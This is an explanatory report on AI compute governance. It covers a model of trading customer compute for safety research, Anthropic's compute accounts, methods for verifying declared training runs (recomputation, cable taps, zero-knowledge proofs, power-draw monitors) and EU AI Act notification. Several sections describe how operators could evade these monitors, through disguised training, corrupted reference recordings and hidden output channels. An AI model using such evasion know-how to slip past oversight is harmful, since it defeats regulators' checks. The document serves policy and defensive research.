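The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The company's compute doubles every six months. Capability advances with the square root of the compute used for research, so halving that compute slows progress by about 29%. In the model, the probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, is 75% at full speed. Gan takes that figure from an example by AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate.

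A regulator tries to reduce this probability within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no advance in capability may be delayed by more than 12 months. The model has only one company, which has no aims of its own. The regulator can observe and enforce every allocation, and the danger ends when the period does.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s:

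learning speed = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

At a constant rate, customers can give up enough compute to raise the safety share to 14.8%, which makes learning 36% faster. In the model, the probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to about 58%, or to 51% if the company does most of the extra safety work early. If the company instead reaches 14.8% by relabeling some of its capability research as safety research, its work doesn't change and the probability stays at 75%, even though the published share is the same.

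How a regulator labels the company's existing work can also change who should give up compute. When the period ends, capability research is no longer needed and customers can have its compute, so slowing that research makes them wait longer. Gan calculates the share of compute customers would have to be able to use at that point for it to be better to take safety compute from them than from capability research. With 5% of compute in safety research at the start, that share is 63.5%. Customers could get at most 95%, so the safety compute should come from them if they can use it all. With 18% in safety research at the start, the required share is 91.1%, but customers could get at most 82%, so the safety compute should come from capability research. A regulator who used a looser definition of safety research could therefore get the opposite advice about the same company.

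These break-even points depend heavily on how quickly extra services lose value to customers. With 5% in safety research, the break-even share is 36.5% if extra services never lose value, 240% if they lose it quickly, and almost 60,000% under the fastest decline Gan tests. Anything above 100% means capability research should pay, however much compute customers could use. The model is more convincing as evidence that labels matter than as a guide to who should pay.

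Gan also tests how well a regulator does if it must fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In ten of the 13 possibilities tested, safety research doesn't advance capability. In those ten, at the 11.5% limit, the fixed shares give a probability of catastrophe within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with constant shares. When safety research does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, assuming customers can use all the compute that becomes free. Knowing in advance whether safety research advances capability would remove the gap, but knowing whether it is unproductive wouldn't reduce it.

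The gap arises because mixed work in Gan's model means less delay and a smaller loss for customers, so an informed regulator could choose more safety research. Dean and Larsen have a different concern, that mixed work would weaken a slowdown. In both cases, the regulator needs to know which safety projects also advance capability. The test assumes a regulator can find this out perfectly and at no cost, so it probably overstates the benefit of trying to find out.

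Gan applies the model to Anthropic, whose accounts show that computing for paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. In the model, the compute for extra safety should come from capability research whenever capability research gets more than 64% of the total, however much compute customers could use. Gan accepts that the accounts can't rule out a share below 64%, which would result if free users, safety research and other internal uses made up more than nine points of the 73. Where the compute for safety should come from would then depend on how much of the freed compute customers could use.

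Anthropic has also published a figure for safety, but it would be hard to audit. It estimates that safety took about 6% of its research compute, based on best-effort labels for a single week, and it says that it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". If research takes between 60% and 73% of Anthropic's compute, safety gets about 4% of the total. Relabeling 5% of research compute from capabilities to safety would raise safety's share of research compute from about 6% to about 11%.

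## Can a declared workload be proved by recomputing it?

Arguments about labels depend on the jobs in the log having actually run. A verifier can test this by recomputation, which means repeating part of a declared workload to see whether it gives the recorded result. In principle, the same code, data and starting weights (the model's initial parameters) should always produce the same model.

### Shavit's 2023 design

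*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early design for checking training runs this way. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

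An inspector then picks chips at random and reads their snapshots, which are useful because they come from the chips and not from the developer's files. For each snapshot, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to the weights in it, and the two sides rerun parts of that transcript in a way that keeps the data confidential.

Shavit assumes that the developer will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Random inspection can deter such a developer, since one failed check would expose it.

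Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems, not a finished system. It needs security features that many chips already sold lacked, and governments might not be able to find the older chips. The 2026 designs therefore try to work with chips as they are.

### Commitments and the basic check

A hash is a short string that a public formula calculates from a file. The common formula SHA-256 always gives 256 bits, whether the file is an email or a whole model. Changing one character in the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore send the verifier a hash today and keep the file secret. If the developer hands over the file next year, the verifier can hash it and compare the two hashes to see whether it is the same file. Sending the hash is called a commitment, because the developer can no longer change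 the file unnoticed.

For a long training run, the developer can combine many hashes in a Merkle tree by hashing each item, then hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. To reveal one item out of a million, the developer gives the verifier that item and about 20 other hashes, which are enough to recalculate the root.

The basic check has four steps.

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals, along with the settings and the order of the data. It sends the verifier the root before it knows what the verifier will check.
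2. The verifier picks a segment at random, such as steps 41,000 to 41,100.
3. The developer hands over the weights at the start of the segment, the code and the data, with the hashes that connect them to the root.
4. The verifier runs the segment, hashes the weights that come out and compares the result with the commitment.

The sampling arithmetic is the same as for job logs, so the verifier needs no more checks for a run with ten million segments than for one with ten thousand. Storage limits how short the segments can be. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving them after every step would soon fill a large storage system.

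A match is good evidence for a claim about how much compute was used, because the verifier can count the operations in each segment and multiply by the number of segments. But the verifier also has to know where the starting weights came from, because a transcript that begins with a partly trained model leaves out the compute used to train it up to that point. A match also doesn't show what the work was for.

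### Why the same code gives different numbers

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and ends at 100 after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip split them differently, which changes the order of addition. The small differences grow over many training steps, so two runs that both follow the declared workload can end with different weights and completely different hashes.

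In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained an image classifier on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software version, random seed and settings meant to make results repeatable. Its accuracy still varied by chip (89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%), as did its scores for individual images. A verifier could accept nearly identical weights, but the researchers cite several studies showing that a dishonest trainer can exploit that tolerance.

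Their solution is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round. If the model uses 32-bit numbers, the trainer calculates each intermediate result in 64 bits. Differences between chips first appear in the extra digits, and rounding usually removes them. Rounding fails to remove them when two results are on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, one chip might get 2.3449 and another 2.3451, which round to 2.34 and 2.35. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded in such close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

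With these logs, all three types of chip produced exactly the same weights. The experiments covered ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. If the trainer and auditor get different results, they compare their Merkle trees, halving the range of training steps each time until they find the step where they diverged. With 1,000 saved points, this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge has to rerun only the disputed part.

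The method requires the auditor to repeat the whole training run, and the trainer to use slower, high-precision arithmetic and store the rounding logs. An earlier method that compared weights at every step would have needed more than 140 times the storage. Llama 3.1 405B has about 3,500 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in the experiment, so the results are weak evidence of how much computing and storage it would take to check a leading developer's training run.

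### Progress since 2024

Engineers have since become better at preventing the differences. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report that inference is already exactly repeatable with many fast software packages, provided the chip type, software and batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) stay the same. They also cite software published by DeepSeek that makes its V4 model's output repeatable with "supposedly minimal" overhead.

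The verifier may not need the same type of chip as the developer. Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a program on other hardware can imitate the original chip's rounding if the developer logs the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch sizes, and how it split the model among chips. He has demonstrated this for inference with Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using a proof of concept that he has not optimised for speed.

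Training remains harder to verify by recomputing. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reported that making training exactly repeatable added an overhead of only 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. However, with today's repeatable settings, one common way of splitting a large model among chips would lose 64% to 89% of its communication speed. The paper proposes new software to avoid this.

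### Tapping the cables

Cankaya is the lead author of two designs that take their evidence from network cables, so the verifier doesn't need special chips. The first is the paper with Kryś. The second, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a complete system that two rival states could use. It builds on the first, so their agreement isn't independent support for the idea.

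In the first design, network taps hash everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data. A glass splitter on the verifier's cable gives the developer a copy of whatever the verifier gets, so the developer can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else leaks out. Another component overwrites the parts of network messages that could carry hidden information and sends the messages on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to the random numbers this component needs, so that neither controls the result.

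Hashes don't protect very short messages, because the verifier could hash every likely message and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could identify a meaningful passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together.

Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. The developer sends the data to a sealed facility, not to the verifier. In Cankaya's system, this facility is inside the developer's data centre and contains at least three small clusters from different supply chains. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and reruns the work. A result leaves the facility only if all the clusters agree, and it normally reveals nothing except that the sample passed.

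The fast chips that rerun the work can be ordinary, untrusted ones. A small, simple computer gives them the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed output, so they can match it only by doing the calculation. If a sample fails, somebody has to decide whether the cause was cheating or a hardware fault.

Cankaya wants enough evidence to identify every pass through a model. He argues that totals, such as a model's training compute, aren't enough to tell whether a state is obeying rules like a ban on unapproved models. A regulator that only wants to check a compute threshold could manage with less evidence.

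Nobody has built the tap device. Cankaya and colleagues call their proposal "conceptual for now", and it has run only as a Python simulation, which processed about 39 megabits per second. By their high estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, about 8,000 times as much. Speed probably isn't the main obstacle, since other teams have built equipment that filters traffic at 100 gigabits per second and a data centre could use many devices in parallel. Nobody has tested whether skilled attackers could defeat the combined system, and that matters more than speed.

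Storage looks affordable. For the same cluster, the developer would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of data a year, which would require about €22.5 million in hard drives. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the data centre's cost, even though they deliberately assume very inefficient storage.

The largest unsolved problem with recomputation is information hidden in the model's own output. If the rerun has to tolerate small rounding differences, each token could carry about 0.1 bits that the verifier can't check. For 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the developer controls every answer and runs all the chips at full capacity. Eliminating the rounding differences would make exact reruns possible and remove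 most of the problem.

Taps are also easier to use for inference than for training. A few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, and the text going in and out amounts to little data. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the taps would have to surround the whole training cluster or handle the very fast links inside it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers involved. The developer turns the calculation into equations, commits to all the intermediate values and answers random challenges about them. If any value is wrong, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent.

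*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) applies this to training. The developer proves that it trained a model correctly on data it had committed to, without revealing anything more about the model or the data. The training method is often a trade secret, but it usually stays visible because it is written into the proof or the verifier's software, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

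Anyone can check a proof within seconds, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens takes close to 15 minutes. Proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. AI chips are built for short, approximate numbers, while proofs need exact arithmetic, often on much longer numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value.

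Xia and colleagues describe a kind of proof that needs less computation, which certifies that a finished model reaches a given score on inputs the auditor chose. Because it covers only the finished model, the computation it needs doesn't grow with the length of training. But it also doesn't show how many steps the developer took to reach the score, so it can't be used to check a compute claim.

Sampling can make even slow proofs useful. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If it used 100 of the chips to produce proofs, it could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of all requests broke the rules. The calculation uses the measured speed for a 13-billion-parameter model, and he expects a model 100 times larger to need ten times as many chips for the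 same result. Existing proofs cover a simplified whole-number version of the model, which rounds slightly differently from the one that served the customer.

### The June 2026 proposal for frontier training

Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proving a training run with existing techniques would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the cost could be far lower if the prover does not try to prove the whole run at once.

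Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training method. During training, it commits to selected intermediate results from every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks a step, and the developer reruns it on ordinary chips. The proof software checks a random sample of the numbers against the commitments and the rules of the chips' actual arithmetic. With a sample of 4,605 numbers, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the numbers is about 1 in 10^20. An error that affects one number in 10,000 would escape a single check of that size about 63% of the time, so catching rare errors takes more checks.

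The proposal also includes a running count of compute. The developer commits in advance to a maximum number of FLOP, each step adds its operations to a public total, and the proof fails if the total exceeds the limit. This would suit the EU's compute threshold well if the regulator only needs to count that one training run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months and add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the extra cost would come from making the training exactly repeatable, and the rest mainly from calculating the commitments. The system doesn't exist yet, and the paper marks its target values as "not yet measured".

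The estimates also cover only part of what leading developers do. The design doesn't yet handle reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, the traffic between chips in one server, or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3.

Thirteen problems remain open. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to change each weight. According to the paper, nobody has demonstrated this for a model with a million or more parameters. This seems to conflict with the paper's own description of a system that proved the backward pass in fine-tuning for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The paper may mean a proof of the exact arithmetic on the chip, which the earlier system did not provide. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failure on this problem would force them to redesign the protocol, so 36 months looks optimistic.

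### Chips that vouch for themselves

Some AI chips, including the H100, already support confidential computing with a secure mode called a trusted execution environment, in which the chip signs a statement about what it ran. This is faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier must trust the chip's maker and design. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one GPU destroys the guarantee.

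An American regulator might reasonably trust Nvidia's signature on a statement about an American company's work, but the Chinese government would have much less reason to. Cankaya doubts that rival states can ever agree on a complex chip to trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering its chemical composition, and that this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect new chips designed for verification to take six to ten years.

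The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it proves | Whose hardware to trust | Secrets exposed | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip snapshots and transcripts | Weights on inspected chips came from declared training | The developer's chips and their built-in software | Few, if the joint rerun is secure | Not measured | Design from 2023 |
| Recomputation with rounding logs | Declared training gives the recorded weights | The auditor's own | Auditor sees the code, data and weights | Full rerun, plus slower training | Works on models up to 117 million parameters |
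| Network taps and sealed facility | Sampled traffic matches declared work | Each side trusts its own; both inspect the optical parts | Hashes and a short verdict | Target below 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally 1% | Design and slow simulation |
| Existing zero-knowledge proofs | A defined calculation gave the stated result | None | Usually the model's design and training method | About 1,000 times the work for a fine-tuning step | Works for single passes and steps, up to 13 billion parameters |
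| June 2026 training proposal | Sampled steps followed the committed method | The auditor's taps | Number of layers and approximate size | 2–10% of training cost, estimated | Proposal with 13 open problems |
| Trusted execution environment | This chip ran this code | The chip maker's | Few, if the chip is secure | Some slowdown | On sale |

Plain recomputation is the most practical choice for an auditor whom the company already trusts with its code, because the need for secrecy makes most of the other methods complicated. Rival states would need something closer to the taps or the zero-knowledge proofs, and neither is ready.

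### Work that nobody declared

Suppose a company with 10,000 H100s declares a single training run that took 30 days and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier recomputes thousands of random segments, and all of them match. The declared run used 40% of the chips' peak speed. If the chips could sustain 60%, they could have done another 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the same 30 days, half as much as the declared run. As with job logs, checking a larger sample wouldn't reveal any extra work.

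Cankaya and colleagues argue that enough successful checks would rule out hidden workloads, since the cluster would have had no time or capacity left. This holds only if the declared work uses nearly all of the cluster's capacity, so the verifier has to know how many chips there are and how fast they could have run. Cankaya and colleagues suggest comparing the declared output with a simulation of what the hardware could have produced, but leave the details to other researchers' unpublished work.

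The taps make it hard to get a hidden job's results out of the cluster, though they don't stop the job from running. A hidden job with a very small result could still be worth running, and Cankaya and colleagues accept that the taps need support from other measurements inside the cluster. Their design also assumes that guards and sensors prevent any other connection to the outside.

A verifier could also make undeclared training impractical by repeatedly erasing the chips' memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests erasing it every few minutes, so that new versions of a model disappear before anyone can finish copying them to the servers that would run them. Its author guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way around this, if they could at all. Erasing memory this often may be difficult. Cankaya describes a method in which the verifier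 fills the memory with random data and then checks that it is there, but he expects this to take tens of minutes for a group of servers, and hours if the verifier also overwrites their disks.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* tries to prove the absence of training directly. The paper argues that inference is naturally compartmentalised, which, as the name suggests, means that separate groups of chips can do it independently. It also argues that training a leading model can't be compartmentalised, and it introduces protocols for checking whether a data centre's work is. A verifier could then rule out a large training run without identifying every job, which would avoid much of the accounting that recomputation requires.

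All these methods apply only to chips that the verifier knows about, and they rely heavily on data and access that the developer provides. A chip's electricity use, however, depends on what the chip is doing, regardless of what the developer has declared.

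## What can power and other physical measurements show?

A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch, so its power draw changes with the work it is doing. An idle chip still draws some power, because a little current leaks through its circuits and parts of it have to stay on, but this draw is low and fairly steady. Training and inference each have a recognisable pattern of power draw.

During training, a chip repeats a short cycle many thousands of times. It runs the forward pass, then the backward pass, and then updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found the weight update the easiest part to recognise. It probably spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory, so the current dips. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all exchange results at the same moment in each cycle,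 about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building pulses.

Inference lacks training's steady rhythm. Reading a prompt takes a short burst of heavy arithmetic, while writing the answer depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory. A busy server handles many requests at once, and they start and finish at irregular times. Inference also uses less energy because it needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) estimates that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

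### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power, temperature, clock speed and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether such readings, known as telemetry, can reveal training. They recorded nine types of reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, about 117 GPU-hours in total. The runs included training, inference and other jobs such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then built a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, which told training from everything else correctly 98.2% of the time.

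They also tested 20 families of disguised training over five rounds, improving the classifier after each one. To see how it would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they left one family at a time out of its training examples and tested it on that family. Mean accuracy was 95.2% across the 18 families designed without access to the classifier's internals, and 92.2% across all 20.

These averages give every family equal weight, but a dishonest operator would choose whichever worked best. Accuracy fell to 80.4% and 59.1% on the two hardest of the 18 families, and to 42.6% on the hardest case of all, where the attacker had studied the classifier. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time, so the main danger is one the verifier hasn't seen. Training spread over several chips was easier to catch, with a detection rate of at least 99.6% on servers with up to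 eight chips.

The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.06% of permitted work. If 100,000 chips were all doing permitted work, a single round of checks would flag about 3,000 of them.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. But software under the operator's control reads the counters, so a dishonest operator could report false values, just as it could write false logs. Rahman and Tajdari's approach would therefore need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, signed data, and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring software.

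### A probe on the power cable

A verifier can avoid this problem by clamping its own probe around the cable that supplies the chip. The measurement never passes through the operator's software, so to falsify it the operator has to change what the chip does. Gargiulo and Kulp note that this method requires physical access to the machines, protection against tampering with the probe and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

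Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Several studies began to do so that autumn. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on language models that were not in its training data.

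They also tested four disguises, each time training the classifier without examples of the disguise being tested. The classifier caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a check for the dip during the weight update raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. In the four models for which they report the effect on speed, the disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

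### Checking against declared work

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether a GPU's supply current looks like that of the work the operator declared. The detector is trained only on recordings of permitted work, so the verifier doesn't have to anticipate every way an operator might disguise other work.

Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 NVL chip. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip idled, ran inference, did non-AI work or trained a small language model with 168 million parameters. He divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 numbers for each, including measures of how the signal was spread across frequencies. He then fitted a statistical model only to windows of idling and inference, which he treated as permitted work. The model scores each new window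 by how much it differs from permitted work. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold, so that about 5% of their windows exceeded it.

The model flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson turned it into a continuous monitor by starting a new window every second and raising an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold. On the test day, he hid 192 training episodes, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. He excluded four that the recordings cut short, and the monitor detected all the other 188. An alarm was already on when 47 of these began. For the other 141, the median delay was 3.0 seconds. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

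These results are strong, but they cover only one chip and a very small model. The margin was also thin. Permitted windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, while training and undeclared non-AI work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to his detector, and he left out the kind that was hardest for earlier classifiers to detect.

He also tested two detectors built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings on his own data. One flagged every window of prompt reading as training, and the other missed one disguised run completely. Differences in the recording equipment may explain some of this, but the results suggest that a verifier can't assume a classifier built in one setting will work in another.

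An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, so an inspector would still have to find out what the chip had been doing. The permitted work in his test included no training, and if a company had declared some training, hidden training of a similar kind could look much the same. The method therefore suits a rule that restricts chips to inference better than it suits an audit of a company's research, and it can't distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

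### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor's reference is a set of recordings of permitted work, made on a chip the operator controls. Some mistakes in these recordings are obvious. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time, which made it useless, but a verifier would notice the mistake.

A corrupt reference is more dangerous. When Kimpson included training in the reference, the monitor missed hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working properly. An honest mistake can have the same effect. In one test, he used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out of the model, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes.

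The verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This would expose the honest mistake, since that monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows of known training. But a corrupt reference could still go undetected, because a monitor can detect ordinary training and still miss disguised training.

Kimpson therefore says the verifier must witness the recording and be sure that the operator can't train during it. This is hard because the verifier must rule out training before it has a working monitor. Recomputing the recorded work would help only if that work left the chip no spare capacity. One visit may not be enough either, because a monitor that used a short reference recording from a single day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days.

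### From one chip to 100,000

One false alarm in 8.8 hours is manageable for a single chip. If a company had 100,000 chips and each had its own monitor with the same alarm rate, there would be

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour,

or about three every second. To limit false alarms to ten a day across the company, each monitor could raise only one in 240,000 hours, about 27,000 times fewer than in Kimpson's test.

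The 11,000 is a rough figure because it comes from a single alarm. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm occurred. The monitor raised no false alarms during inference, but Kimpson had less than half an hour of declared inference to test it on. His 95% upper bound for inference is 6.3 false alarms per chip per hour, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. The true rate could be close to zero, and estimating it more precisely would require much longer recordings of busy chips.

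The calculation assumes that each chip has its own independent monitor and that the verifier investigates every alarm. But a large training run uses thousands of chips at once, so the verifier could wait until many monitors raise alarms together. If each false alarm lasts ten seconds, 11,000 false alarms an hour would mean about 30 at any moment, while a training run on 1,000 chips could set off up to 1,000 alarms at once. A verifier that investigated only when at least 100 monitors were in alarm would almost never respond to false alarms alone and would still catch the run.

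This works only if the false alarms are independent. A software update or a hot afternoon could change the current on every chip at once. In Kimpson's recordings, the model flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day but 9% the next day. A similar shift across a whole data centre could set off thousands of monitors together. The rule would also miss any run on fewer than 100 chips unless enough false alarms occurred at the same time.

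Combining detectors could also reduce false alarms. Kimpson ran a classifier on the test day too, and like the other monitor, it detected all 188 episodes. The classifier's three false alarms on declared work came during inference, while the other monitor's only false alarm came during idling. Raising an alarm only when both detectors did would have avoided all four. However, both detectors used the same current, so a distortion in it could cause errors in both.

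A power meter at the wall would add information because it measures power drawn outside the GPU, which the GPU's own counters don't include. Rahman and Tajdari found that some disguised jobs on a desktop computer drew 180 to 230 watts outside the GPU, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

A verifier could also use one meter for the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this on simulated data. Their software looks for the roughly once-a-second pulse of training and follows it as it speeds up or slows down. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes. It raised false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations, or about three times a day.

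They also tested eight kinds of disguise. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of those runs. The daily check had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or about one every three years. In small-scale tests, training with this disguise took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

Using one meter per building makes the number of alarms easier to manage, but nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real data centre. The method detects a rhythm, not training itself, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger an alarm. It also covers only training in which the chips work in step.

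### How much computing could a power trace hide?

The same three researchers are much less optimistic about using power to measure quantity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate the most hidden work a chip could do without its total energy use contradicting its declaration. They express this maximum, β, as a fraction of all the operations the chip could do in the period using the declared number format:

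β = the smaller of h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b and (1 − h) × γ

The first expression is the energy limit. In it, h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The verifier knows only that each declared operation uses between r_low and r_high units of energy. A hidden operation uses at least r_hidden units, and b allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws for anything other than calculation.

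The second expression is the capacity limit, since hidden work must fit into the time declared work leaves free. If the hidden work uses a faster number format, γ is how many times faster that format is.

The researchers measured these quantities on Nvidia A100s. Declared 16-bit operations took 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, and the cheapest hidden 8-bit operations took 0.51. The b was about 0.26, and γ was 2. The worst case is a chip that spends 42% of its capacity on declared work:

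energy limit: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

capacity limit: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The result can exceed 1 because it is measured against the most 16-bit operations the chip could have done over the whole period, and 8-bit operations are faster. Here, the meter readings can't rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times that maximum. The calculation may allow for combinations that no real job could achieve, but Kimpson and colleagues also ran jobs that hid 0.41 times the maximum without using more energy than the declared work could explain, so the true worst case is between 0.41 and 1.16.

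The bound assumes a perfect meter that nobody has tampered with. It also assumes that the declared work ran in the declared format, which the verifier has to establish by other means, such as recomputation. The bound falls with more information or narrower assumptions. Each row in the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Largest hidden share (β) |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in 16-bit | 1.16 |
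| The verifier reruns the work to measure its energy use | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two AI workloads the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, not starting cold | 0.059 |

The bound drops to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking clock speed is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. The 0.34 figure also depends on an assumed difference in energy use between the verifier's chips and the operator's.

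If even a 0.059 share of the work on 100,000 H100s could be hidden, it could reach about 1.5 × 10^25 operations in a month, more than the EU threshold. But the researchers measured only one model of GPU, using its own energy counter, and they offer no bound for a whole data centre.

Kimpson led both this study and the more encouraging one in November, and the two don't contradict each other. The bound on how much work the chip did uses only total energy, while the November detector uses moment-to-moment changes in the current to check whether the chip did the declared work. Two jobs can use the same total energy but have very different current patterns, so the detector may spot hidden work that the total can't rule out.

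The bound and the November test also make different assumptions about a dishonest operator. The bound assumes the operator can get the best value of every quantity at once, which may be impossible on a real chip, so it may be too pessimistic. The November test used five fixed disguises, and an operator who knew the detector might do better, so its detection rate may be too optimistic. Testing the monitor against people who can study it and adapt would show how much its success depends on those five disguises.

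## How does the European Union review compute notifications?

The European Union's AI Act already requires some developers to file a compute figure with the European Commission, whereas power monitors and recomputation are still mostly experimental. The Commission reviews the case through its AI Office, and the outcome determines the developer's duties. The rules cover any company that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

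The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the changes line by line. The Commission marks amended passages in its published text of the current Act, and it marks none in Articles 51, 52, 91, 92 and 101, which contain most of the procedure for compute.

### Filing the figure

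Article 51 classifies the models covered by the 10^25 FLOP presumption as general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Commission must change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. The current text still sets it at 10^25.

Because of the presumption, the Commission doesn't have to show that a model is unusually capable. It only needs the compute figure, which the developer has to supply. The notification under Article 52 is due within two weeks and must contain the information needed to show that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, that means an estimate in FLOP to two significant figures and a description of the method, including any approximations. The guidelines don't require the developer to attach job logs or cloud bills.

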